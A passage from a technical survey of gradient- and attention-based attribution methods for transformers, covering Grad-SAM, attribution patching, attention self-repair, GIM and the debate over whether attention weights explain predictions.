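| Positive gradients only | 0.911 | 0.946 |
| Weight × positive gradients (Grad-SAM) | 0.921 | 0.949 |

Dropping the negative gradients accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and the attention weights add little. In a second test, which masked the top-ranked tokens instead, Grad-SAM ranked first on three of four datasets. On the fourth, which contains news articles, a baseline that uses the attention of BERT's classification token did better.

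Surprisingly, the signed product does worse than attention weights alone. Tiny weights can't fully explain this, because multiplying by a tiny weight already makes the entry small. It may also be because the products depend on the value bias, as described earlier. A bias that lowered all the value effects of the example head by 1 would make the products −0.80, 0 and 0.15, so the position with the most attention would rank last. Grad-SAM would give 0, 0 and 0.15, and token B would disappear from the map. Discarding negative values limits the damage, but the results still depend on the bias.

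Cui and colleagues examined why later methods also keep only the positive part, and found little justification beyond habit and how poor the alternatives look. In images of two animals, the positive-only map often assigns some relevance to the wrong animal.

### Gradient-weighted rollout

Attention rollout multiplies the attention patterns of successive layers after averaging the heads. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replace the plain average, since heads differ in importance, with an average of the positive products:

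$$\bar{A} = \operatorname{mean}_h \big( \nabla A_h \odot A_h \big)^{+}, \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A} R.$$

Here $A_h$ is the attention pattern of head $h$, $\nabla A_h$ is the derivative of $y$ with respect to it, and the raised plus sign means negative entries are set to zero. The matrix $R$ starts as the identity, and each layer updates it in turn. After the last update, the row for the position that makes the prediction holds the token scores. Unlike plain rollout, this map depends on $y$, and a head that copies nothing from the start token adds nothing directly to that token's score.

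The identity matrix still represents the residual stream, and its scale is still a guess. If the example head were the whole model, the last row of $R$ would be 0, 0.15 and 1.20, including the 1 that the identity adds at token C's own position. Measuring $y$ in units one tenth the size would change the row to 0, 1.5 and 3. Token C's score would fall from eight times token B's to twice token B's, though the model had not changed. Chefer and colleagues noticed that the gradient-weighted entries tend to be small compared with the identity, and they rescale these entries in the rules for attention between text and images, but not in the rule above.

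### Integrated gradients over attention weights

The product uses the slope at the recorded weights. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, average the slope along a path instead, scaling all the attention weights of a layer from zero up to their actual values:

$$\mathrm{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y(tA)}{\partial A_h}\, dt.$$

Twenty steps were enough for BERT, and a 128-token text took about a second. The example head's scores are again 0, 0.15 and 0.20, because $y$ is linear in the weights and so has a constant slope. The method therefore differs from the simple product only where later computation is non-linear.

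In one example, BERT had to decide whether two sentences contradict each other. One head gave large attention weights to the separator token, but that token received little attribution. The highest attribution scores connected "don't" in the first sentence with "I know" in the second.

Removing heads provides better evidence. Hao and colleagues ranked BERT's heads by their largest attribution, averaged over 200 examples, and kept only the top 10%. On a dataset with three possible answers, accuracy was still about 60%, compared with about 40% when heads were ranked by weight times gradient. When fewer heads were removed, the two rankings worked about equally well. Hao and colleagues also took the word patterns with the highest attributions and inserted them into other texts. One pattern cut accuracy on one class from 82.87% to 0.8%, which shows that it strongly affects the model.

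*Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026) argues that zero attention isn't a neutral starting point for the path, since the residual stream and other heads stay active. Each head's weights also sum to less than one along the path, which doesn't happen in normal softmax attention.

Integrated gradients can also explain an attention weight itself. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) starts with all scores at zero, where every position has the same weight, and scales the scores up to their actual values. It divides the change in one weight among the components that supplied the scores. If $c_{ij}$ is what component $i$ adds to the score of position $j$, its share of the weight on position $s$ is

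$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 p_s(t) \Big( c_{is} - \sum_j c_{ij}\, p_j(t) \Big) dt,$$

where $p_j(t)$ is the weight of position $j$ at step $t$ of the path. A component that raises all scores equally gets zero, as it should, because it changes no weight.

In the example head, suppose that a separate component supplies each score. Token B's weight falls from 0.333 to 0.15. Its own score contributes +0.204 to this change, and the start token's score contributes −0.387. This explains why token B's weight is so small despite its positive score, which a list of feature pairs for token B does not explain.

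### Saturated weights

The derivative with respect to an attention score fails in a way that simple arithmetic makes clear. Take a head with two source positions, where the first has a value effect of 1 and the second of 0, so that $y$ equals the first position's weight. If the first score exceeds the second by 6, that weight is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-6}} = 0.9975,$$

and its slope is 0.9975 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.0025. The softmax is saturated: small changes in the score have almost no effect.

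Replacing the first position's key with one that moves the gap from 6 to −6 lowers the weight to 0.0025, a change of −0.995. A linear estimate multiplies the change in the score by the slope and gives −12 × 0.0025 = −0.03, which misses 97% of the effect.

Researchers run into this when they use gradients to save on interventions. Activation patching needs a forward pass for every activation it imports from another prompt, and on a 1,024-token prompt the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

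$$\hat{I}(n) = (n' - n) \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial n}.$$

Here $n$ is the activation on the prompt under study and $n'$ is its value on the other prompt. The formula resembles gradient times input, but uses a real activation instead of the zero baseline.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that attribution patching often overlooks important queries and keys, because these feed directly into the softmax. Their improved method, AtP\*, computes this step exactly. It runs the softmax again with the patched query or key, takes the change in each attention weight, and uses gradients only from there on:

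$$\hat{I} = \sum_j (s'_j - s_j)\, \frac{\partial y}{\partial s_j}.$$

In the two-position case, this gives −0.995, the correct answer. For the example head, suppose a patched key raises token C's score from 0 to ln 21. The weights become 0.40, 0.075 and 0.525, and $y$ rises by 1.825. Using the derivative with respect to the score gives an estimated rise of 0.1825 × ln 21 ≈ 0.56, while the AtP\* formula gives exactly 1.825. In a full model, the formula still only approximates the effect of everything after the attention weights. For all queries and keys together, the correction takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

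AtP\* also addresses a second kind of error, which occurs when a component's direct effect on $y$ nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −1, the estimated total is zero, so a small error hides the component. AtP\* therefore repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute estimates. The two effects are unlikely to cancel in every pass.

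Kramár and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They ranked activations by estimated effect, checked them in that order with activation patching, and counted the forward passes needed to find those with the largest true effects. In one test on Pythia-12B, the prompt asked which country Barcelona is in, and the replacement activations came from the same prompt about Beijing. Plain attribution patching ranked many influential queries and keys far too low, and many of these caused large changes in attention weights when patched. Recomputing the softmax corrected most of the errors.

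Plain attribution patching found the important activations faster than the other shortcuts tested, such as patching random groups of activations, and AtP\* was faster still. Both worked almost as well on two unrelated pieces of text. The comparison covers only rankings, so it doesn't show that the estimated effect sizes are accurate. It also assumes that a false alarm only adds an extra check, which is reasonable if researchers check the top results but not if they publish the estimates unchecked.

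### Attention self-repair

Recomputing the softmax doesn't help when several positions supply the same information. Suppose a head has weights of 0.5, 0.5 and almost 0, with value effects 1, 1 and 0. Its output is $y = 1$. The derivative with respect to each of the first two scores is

$$s_j (g_j - y) = 0.5 \times (1 - 1) = 0.$$

Masking the first position sends its weight to the second, which contributes the same amount, so $y$ stays at 1. Masking only the second has no effect either. Masking both sends all the weight to the third position, and $y$ falls to 0.

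Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. Unlike saturation, it makes exact interventions on single positions misleading, not just gradients. The derivative with respect to one score is correctly zero, since changing that score alone does nothing, but a researcher might wrongly conclude that neither position matters. Weight times gradient avoids this mistake by giving each position 0.5, and the two values add up to the effect of masking both.

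Edin and colleagues prove how small the derivative becomes in general. Choose a threshold $\epsilon$ and call a position significant if its weight exceeds it. The proposition assumes that all significant positions have the same value effect. This is a weaker condition than having the same value vectors, since the vectors may differ in ways that don't affect $y$. For every significant position $j$,

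$$\left| \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j} \right| \le \epsilon \, s_j \sum_{k \text{ negligible}} |g_j - g_k|.$$

The proof starts from the derivative, which equals $s_j \sum_k s_k (g_j - g_k)$. The terms for other significant positions vanish because those positions have the same value effect as position $j$, and each remaining term contains a weight of at most $\epsilon$.

For example, if the weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, the derivative with respect to either of the first two weights is 1, but the derivative with respect to either of their scores is only 0.495 × 0.01 ≈ 0.005.

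An attention sink largely prevents self-repair. If a start token with no value effect has a weight of 0.8 and two positions with value effects of 1 have weights of 0.1 each, then $y$ is 0.2. Masking one of these two positions sends most of its weight to the start token, and $y$ falls to 0.11. The assumption fails here because the start token is significant but has a different value effect.

Edin and colleagues searched for self-repair in seven language models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. They considered only attention rows that contained one of the top 1% of weights, ranked by weight times gradient, and in which all positions with weights above 0.01 had nearly equal value effects. Every input had such rows, averaging between 65 and 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. In these rows, blocking the two highest scores together consistently had more effect than the sum of the effects of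 blocking each alone. A model with 512 heads produces about 170,000 attention rows for a 336-token text, so self-repair affects a small minority of rows, though the search concentrated on the important ones.

### Changing the backward pass

The ordinary derivative can be misleading, so some methods change the rules of the backward pass. The forward pass and the prediction stay the same, but the resulting numbers are no longer derivatives of the model.

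The simplest change is to treat attention weights as constants. This removes the key and query paths, so gradient times input on the example head becomes 0, 0.15 and 0.20, the same as the contributions, and the scores add up to $y$. The normalisation divisor is usually held constant too. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes this approach as CP-LRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with $y$ at the output and works back through the layers, dividing it among each layer's inputs in proportion to what they contributed. Edin and colleagues object that blocking the path through the attention weights may discard crucial information. For example, the earlier tokens that determine where an induction head attends act through its queries and keys, so they would get no credit for that effect.

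AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps these paths open. Where the model multiplies an attention weight by a value, AttnLRP gives half the relevance to each. It then passes relevance from the weights to the scores by the rule

$$R(a_j) = a_j \Big( R(s_j) - s_j \sum_k R(s_k) \Big).$$

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives the same rule from the ordinary softmax derivative and gradient times input. AttnLRP therefore doesn't solve self-repair. In the example with two equal positions, if each weight has relevance 0.5, each score receives $a_j (0.5 - 0.5 \times 1) = 0$. The rule also contains the score itself, so, like gradient times input, it depends on any constant added to all the scores.

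Edin and colleagues designed Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) with self-repair in mind. GIM makes three changes to the backward pass:

- **Softmax:** It divides the attention scores by a temperature of 2 before recomputing the weights used in the softmax derivative. This makes the weights more even.
- **Normalisation:** It holds the divisor of each normalisation layer constant. Otherwise, removing one component would shrink the divisor and amplify the others, which hides part of the effect.
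- **Products:** It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two activations. This corrects the double counting of an input that feeds both the query and the key.

A few lines of code show what the first change does to the head with two nearly redundant positions:

```python
import torch

def score_gradient(a, g, temperature=1.0):
    s = (a / temperature).softmax(dim=0)
    return s * (g - (s * g).sum())

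a = torch.tensor([0.495, 0.495, 0.01]).log()
g = torch.tensor([1., 1., 0.])
print(score_gradient(a, g))         # first two: 0.005
print(score_gradient(a, g, 2.0))    # first two: 0.031
```

The code leaves out a factor of one half that comes from differentiating the division by 2. The higher temperature raises the third position's weight to 0.066, so increasing either of the first two scores now takes more weight from a position with a different value. The derivatives for those two scores become six times as large, but are still far below the positions' contributions of 0.495 each. On Llama 3.2 1B, Edin and colleagues found that the changed derivative came closer than the standard one to the effect of blocking the two highest scores together. They chose the method by trial and error, so this agreement is their main argument for it.

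Halving the gradient is also a rough correction, because it assumes that the researcher's change fully affects both factors. A component's output might feed mainly into a later head's queries and hardly affect its keys, in which case the product wouldn't count it twice.

### Scores on a circuit benchmark

Edge attribution patching is a method for finding a circuit, a small set of connections (edges) between components that is responsible for a behaviour. It applies the attribution patching formula to each edge, multiplying the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input. GIM uses the same formula with its altered gradient.

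Edin and colleagues compared these methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks were completing a sentence with the right name, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. The benchmark keeps the highest-scoring edges and replaces what passes through all the others with activations from a different prompt. If $m$ is the difference between the logits of the correct and the wrong answer, the circuit's faithfulness is

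$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{no edges})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{no edges})}.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under $f$ as the share of edges kept grows from 0.1% to 100%, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between $f$ and 1, and lower is better. These are the averages over all tasks and models:

| Method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
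| Random | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Information flow routes | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

The random score is above zero because the benchmark estimates the area by measuring $f$ at 50% and 100% of the edges and drawing a straight line between them. A circuit that recovers nothing until it contains every edge still gets a CPR of 0.25.

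A circuit that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of 1. A score above 1 means that the circuit prefers the correct answer more strongly than the model does, because it leaves out edges that favour the wrong answer. GIM, with a CPR of 2.13, is therefore good at finding edges that help the correct answer, but its circuits don't necessarily behave most like the model. CMD comes closer to measuring that, and on CMD GIM only ties with integrated gradients. Edin and colleagues consider CMD flawed because it ranks edges by absolute score, which penalises a method for correctly finding edges with a negative effect. Both points seem fair, so it makes sense to read the two scores together.

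The benchmark also includes three results for exact patching of one edge at a time. On GPT-2 small, its CPR was slightly higher than GIM's, 2.30 against 2.24. On Qwen-2.5 0.5B, its CPR was much lower on both tasks, 1.21 against 2.02 and 0.85 against 2.47. Measuring each edge's effect exactly but separately can therefore produce a worse circuit than an approximation that accounts for interactions.

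It is less clear how much of GIM's success comes from its treatment of self-repair. Edin and colleagues removed each of the three changes in turn and measured comprehensiveness, or how much the output changes when the highest-scoring tokens are replaced. For yes-or-no questions on Llama 3.2 1B, full GIM scored 0.69, compared with 0.36 without the normalisation change, 0.45 without the halving, and 0.68 without the softmax change. Removing the softmax change also made little difference on many other combinations of model and task, and for fact-checking on Qwen-2.5 1.5B it raised the score from 0.51 to 0.62. Exceptions included hate-speech detection on Qwen-2.5 3B, where the score fell from 0.63 to 0.50.

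These tests scored tokens because testing circuits takes much more computation. Edin and colleagues expect similar results for circuits. The benchmark scores alone don't show which change produced GIM's gain. AttnLRP, which has no remedy for self-repair, came close to GIM when scoring tokens. On the same yes-or-no questions with Llama 3.2 1B, it reached 0.66, compared with 0.18 for ordinary gradient times input.

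GIM also assumes that all interacting scores change together, which Edin and colleagues call naive. Whether the assumption fits depends on the question. Someone who deletes both statements of a fact that a prompt gives twice wants to know the joint effect, which the standard derivative would miss. If they delete only one, the other can still supply the answer, so a derivative near zero is correct.

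## The dispute over attention as explanation

By 2019, many papers on text models presented attention heatmaps as explanations of the models' predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, such as gradients and leave-one-out scores, which measure how much deleting a word changes the output. Replacing the weights with very different ones should also change the prediction. They found that neither held reliably and concluded that standard attention doesn't provide meaningful explanations. Their critics mostly accept the measurements but question whether a faithful explanation would have to pass these tests.

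The models were mainly recurrent networks, not transformers. A bidirectional LSTM reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each word, its hidden state, which can carry information from the whole text. A single attention layer gives each hidden state a weight, and a final layer turns the weighted sum into a prediction. Each text has only one row of weights, so there is no head or layer to choose. For comparison, Jain and Wallace also trained an averaging model, which computes each word's vector from that word alone.

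### Agreement with gradients and deletions

Jain and Wallace used eight classification datasets and two question-answering datasets. They ranked the words in each text by attention weight and by each of the other measures, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. Kendall's τ is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

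Their gradient score was the absolute value of gradient times input, with the attention weights held constant. In the terms used for the example head, it measures the value path and leaves out the key path. These are the average correlations with attention on six of the datasets, with a range where the classes differed:

| Dataset (average length in tokens) | Gradient, LSTM | Leave-one-out, LSTM | Gradient, averaging model |
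|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews (179) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| SST, sentences from film reviews (19) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Posts about hockey or baseball (115) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records (1,858) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles (761) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| SNLI sentence pairs (14) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

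A τ of 0.37 means the two rankings agree on just over two thirds of the word pairs, where chance would give half. The correlation was statistically significant in nearly every IMDb review, but that is partly because long texts make even a weak correlation easy to detect.

Kendall's τ counts every pair of words, so the order of dozens of irrelevant words can lower it. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but reply that such noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores. Except on SNLI, those two agreed with each other more than either agreed with attention, by over 0.2 on average.

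The higher correlations for the averaging model are partly built in. Let $h_k$ be the hidden state at position $k$, $\theta$ the weights of the final layer and $y$ its raw score. With the attention weights held constant, gradient times input for word $t$ is

$$e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t} y = \sum_k s_k \, (\theta \cdot \delta_{kt}),$$

where $\delta_{kt}$ is the rate at which $h_k$ changes as one scales up the embedding of word $t$. In the averaging model, word $t$ affects only its own hidden state, so a single term remains and the word's attention weight multiplies its score. In the LSTM, word $t$ can affect every hidden state, and its score mixes the attention weights of all positions.

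The weak correlations in the LSTM are therefore some evidence that each hidden state represents more than the word at its position. Jain and Wallace also suspect that this causes the weak correlations. If so, the attention weights may correctly show which hidden states the model used, and the error comes from printing those weights over the original words. Transformers have the same problem after their first layer.

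### Scrambled and adversarial weights

To test the second consequence, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the weights. They first shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. One model rated a film review as almost certainly negative, with a score of 0.01, and gave much of its attention to the word "waste". Shuffling the weights typically changed that score by 0.006. Across the datasets, shuffling made little difference to the output for many texts where one word had a large weight.

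They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the actual ones without changing the output by more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical distributions and 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap. The search often came close to that maximum. For the film review, it found weights that highlighted "was" instead of "waste" and still gave a score of 0.01. Sharply concentrated attention made such weights only slightly harder to find.

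The diabetes records were an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the attention weights usually changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these records are strong evidence for the diagnosis, so a model that doesn't attend to them has no other evidence to use.

How far the search can move the weights depends on how many positions share the attention. The example head has three positions, and the weights furthest from the actual ones that still keep $y$ at 0.35 are 0.9125, 0 and 0.0875, with a JSD of only 0.06. An average IMDb review has 179 positions and still one output number, so the weights can move in 177 independent directions, as long as none becomes negative.

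Jain and Wallace note that the attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the adversarial weights. They also acknowledge that one prediction may have several plausible explanations.

### Are gradients and deletions the right yardstick?

The first conditional assumes that gradients and leave-one-out scores are good enough to judge attention by. Jain and Wallace say that neither is ground truth, but they think poor agreement with both should worry anyone who relies on attention.

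On the example head, the two yardsticks disagree with each other. With the weights held constant, gradient times input gives the contributions 0, 0.15 and 0.20. Removing one position at a time and letting the softmax redistribute its weight changes $y$ as follows:

| Position removed | New $y$ | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Start token | 1.75 | 1.40 |
| Token B | 0.235 | 0.115 |
| Token C | 0.158 | 0.192 |

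Attention ranks the positions start, B, C, while the gradient ranks them C, B, start, so τ between them is −1. Leave-one-out ranks them start, C, B, which gives a τ of 0.33 with attention and −0.33 with the gradient. Someone who trusted leave-one-out would prefer attention to the gradient here, although the start token itself contributes nothing.

Real models can show the same conflict. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, compared attention with five attribution methods on an LSTM and on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The methods were LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of SHAP. DeepLIFT compares each activation with its value on a reference input, so it can give a nonzero score where the gradient is zero. Because DistilBERT has many heads and layers, Neely and colleagues combined its attention weights with attention rollout.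 These are some of the average correlations over 500 texts for each of three trained copies of a model:

| Rankings compared | DistilBERT, SST-2 | DistilBERT, SNLI | LSTM, SST-2 | LSTM, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| DeepLIFT and integrated gradients | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
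| The two versions of SHAP | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.22 |

On DistilBERT, even the two SHAP approximations, which estimate the same quantity, produced nearly unrelated rankings. Strong agreement appeared mainly between methods that share an implementation, such as integrated gradients and the SHAP version built on it. Low agreement between attention and other methods is therefore no reason to single out attention in a transformer.

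Jain and Wallace's first argument is stronger for the recurrent models they studied than for transformers, because in the LSTM the attribution methods agreed well with one another on single texts and less well with attention. Even in the LSTM, the argument is weaker on SNLI, where attribution methods that don't share an implementation agreed with each other about as little as they agreed with attention.

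Neely and colleagues also show that τ can be misleading. In one sentence, almost all the methods highlighted the word "technically", but the average τ between them was 0.01 because they ordered the remaining words differently. Comparing only the top few words would avoid this, but researchers would have to choose how many to compare, and Neely and colleagues find no systematic way to do so across models and tasks.

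Two measures of importance can agree and both be wrong. *GIM* (2025) points out that attention self-repair can make both perturbation and gradient methods underestimate the importance of positions with similar values. Jain and Wallace avoided the softmax part of this problem in their gradients by holding the attention weights constant, but it could still affect their leave-one-out scores.

Neely and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using rank correlation to judge attention. They suggest trying several methods and having people check which explanations match human intuition for the task. Trying several methods follows from their results, but having people check the explanations would test plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg argued that a convincing explanation may still be wrong about the model.

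### Four tests of the second claim

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, find the correlation experiments convincing but criticize the use of adversarial weights. They argue that a set of attention weights is one of several possible explanations, so finding another set that gives the same prediction doesn't make the first set wrong. They also object that Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the layer that computes them and searched for adversarial weights separately for each text. Nobody had shown that a trained model could consistently produce such weights.

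Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the models needed attention at all. They trained LSTMs that had to give every position the same weight and compared their F1 scores with those of ordinary models. On the two news datasets, the score hardly fell, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. It fell from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST, from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb and from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records. They dropped the news datasets, arguing that changing weights a model doesn't need proves nothing about attention. This is a reasonable way to choose datasets, but it doesn't show that the original models didn't use their attention weights, because the uniform models had learned during training to do without them.

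In the second test, Wiegreffe and Pinter measured how much attention varies without an adversary by training eight more models from different random starting points. The attention weights stayed similar on SST but varied widely for records without a diabetes diagnosis, so it is less surprising when an adversary finds very different weights for those records.

For the third test, they gave the LSTM's attention weights to a small network that sees each word in isolation. If the weights were arbitrary, they shouldn't help it. The fourth test trained an adversarial model on the whole dataset. Its training loss for each text was

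$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(s_a \,\|\, s_b),$$

where $a$ is the adversary, $b$ the original model, $\hat{y}$ their output probabilities and $s$ their attention weights. TVD (total variation distance) measures the difference between the two predictions, and the KL divergence measures the difference between the two sets of weights. A higher $\lambda$ pushes the adversary to attend elsewhere, at a possible cost to its imitation of the original predictions.

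Such adversaries exist. On IMDb, one reached a JSD of 0.405 from the original attention with an F1 score of 0.906, slightly above the original model's. But the adversarial weights did poorly when Wiegreffe and Pinter supplied them to the small network, whose F1 scores were:

| Weights supplied to the small network | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
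| Learned by the network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every dataset, so they contain information about which words matter for the task. On SST and IMDb, the adversarial weights performed worse than equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this to mean that adversarial attention can't serve as an equally good explanation.

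That conclusion seems too strong, because the small network doesn't have access to the adversary's hidden states. An LSTM can carry the meaning of "waste" forward into the hidden state at "was". If the adversary then attends to "was", its weights correctly show which hidden state it used, but in the small network the same weights emphasize a useless word. The third and fourth tests therefore show that ordinary attention tends to fall on informative words, not whether a set of weights is faithful to the model that produced it.

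The results for stronger adversaries also support Jain and Wallace more than the main comparison does. With $\lambda = 0.005$, the IMDb adversary's attention had almost no overlap with the original (JSD 0.691), but its F1 score was 0.888, compared with 0.902 for the original. On the diabetes records, the same setting reduced F1 from 0.775 to 0.645. How much attention can change without a large drop in F1 therefore depends heavily on the task. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that attention is easy to manipulate on most of their datasets, but they think the separate search for each text considerably exaggerates the effect.

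The disagreement is partly about what "because" means. Suppose a researcher claims that a model classified a review as negative because it attended to "waste". If this means that the prediction would have changed if the final layer had received different weights, the adversarial search can refute it, even if the model would never produce those weights. If the researcher means only that "waste" was among the positions the model relied on, the search doesn't refute the claim, since the model still used the weights it computed.

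Wiegreffe and Pinter make a related distinction based on what readers want from an explanation. If readers want a plausible rationale, they argue, it doesn't matter that other rationales exist, and human judgement is the right test. If readers want to know which inputs were responsible for the output, Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that it makes sense to require a unique explanation and that their own results are a reason for caution.

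### Which attention weights matter when removed

A more direct test is to remove some of the weights and see whether the prediction changes. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, did this on film, restaurant and product reviews and on questions sorted by topic, with five or ten possible labels. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one and reran the final layer. They compared the importance of hidden states rather than words, so that the mixing of words in earlier layers wouldn't count against attention.

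Their main model combines words into sentence representations and then attends over the sentences. Removing the sentence with the largest weight usually changed the model's output more than removing a random one, and the exceptions mostly involved two sentences with similar weights. But in 84% to 90% of the texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted label. The evidence for a label is often spread over several sentences, any one of which may be enough.

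Serrano and Smith removed positions one at a time until the model's predicted label changed. They ordered the positions by attention weight, by the gradient with respect to each weight, by the product of the two, or at random. If a ranking is good, the label should change after few removals.

Ranking by attention usually did better than random order but often much worse than ranking by the gradient. In ten of the 16 models that mixed information between positions, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the texts. In all 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. Ranking by the product of attention and the gradient often needed slightly fewer removals than ranking by the gradient alone.

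The example head shows why attention can do so badly. Suppose that the predicted label changes when $y$ falls below 0.2. The gradient with respect to the weights ranks token C first, and removing it lowers $y$ to 0.158, which changes the label. Attention ranks the start token first, and removing it raises $y$ to 1.75. Removing token B next puts all the weight on token C and raises $y$ to 4. Removing tokens in order of attention moves $y$ further from the threshold at each step because the attention weights contain no information about the values or the sign of their effects.

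In Serrano and Smith's tests, attention did better when the positions hadn't exchanged information beforehand. It was as good as the gradient, or better, in models that computed each word's vector from that word alone, though "as good" here is approximate. In models that mixed only neighbouring words, the label changed after fewer removals than in recurrent models. This fits the stronger correlations that Jain and Wallace found for their averaging model. Serrano and Smith measured actual changes of label, so the agreement here can't be a by-product of a formula that contains the attention weight.

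In recurrent models that attended over hundreds of words, researchers often had to remove a very large share of the positions to change the prediction, even when they used the better rankings. A heatmap that highlights five words would be a poor summary of such a prediction, whichever ranking was used to select them.

Serrano and Smith tested only the final attention layer, and only on classification tasks. They warn that a change of label would be a poor criterion for a model that generates text, because the most likely next word can change for trivial reasons. They also don't treat the gradient as the correct ranking. Finding the smallest set of positions that changes the label would require trying every combination.

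### The case for saliency

People who look at an attention heatmap usually want to know which input words mattered. In Neely and colleagues' summary, Bastings and Filippova recommend answering that question with attribution methods such as input saliency, which are designed for it, instead of looking for an explanation in the attention mechanism.

The experiments above support this recommendation for models whose earlier layers mix information from different words, since an input gradient traces information back to the word it came from. Saliency has an advantage even without such mixing. In the one-layer classifier that Lopardo and colleagues analysed exactly, the attention weight is only one factor in the gradient.

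Saliency is also preferable because its scores have a sign. The faithfulness violation test removes an explanation's highest-ranked feature and checks whether the output moves in the direction implied by the sign of its score. Removing a position with a positive score should lower $y$. Attention fails this test on the example head, because the start token has the highest weight, 0.80, and removing it raises $y$ by 1.40. Gradient times input and integrated gradients give the start token −0.776 and −0.587, so both correctly indicate that $y$ would rise, but ranking by absolute value discards this advantage.

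Researchers who follow the recommendation must still choose a saliency method, and Neely and colleagues found that on DistilBERT this choice largely determines how tokens are ranked. The recommendation also doesn't cover questions about a single head, such as whether the head attends to the previous token.

### Deletion and infilling in large language models

Most of the original dispute concerned small recurrent classifiers. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compare attention and gradients in seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on four English tasks: short and long film reviews (SST-2 and IMDb), logical relations between two sentences (e-SNLI) and news topics (AG News). Each explanation selects the top 20% of a text's tokens, and the test measures how much of the prediction survives when the model keeps only those:

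$$\mathrm{NSR} = \frac{s(\text{selected tokens}) - s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty input})}.$$

Here $s$ is the model's prediction score. In the paper's illustration, the score is 0.78 for the full text, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", 0.50 for an empty input, and 0.72 for "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone. The two words preserve 0.22/0.28, or 79%, of the prediction.

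That figure means little without knowing how well other words would do. Basu and Chakraborty therefore repeat the calculation with 50 random selections of the same size and report the win rate, the percentage of random selections that the explanation beats. The comparison partly corrects for the strangeness of the shortened text, because the random selections produce strange texts too. These are the win rates for film reviews when the other tokens are deleted:

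| Model | SST-2, attention | SST-2, gradient | IMDb, attention | IMDb, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | 60.6 | 56.0 | 44.0 | 42.6 |
| LFM2 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 50.3 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.2 | 42.4 | 71.3 | 68.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.2 | 46.0 | 52.5 | 47.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4 | 55.4 | 94.9 | 91.4 |
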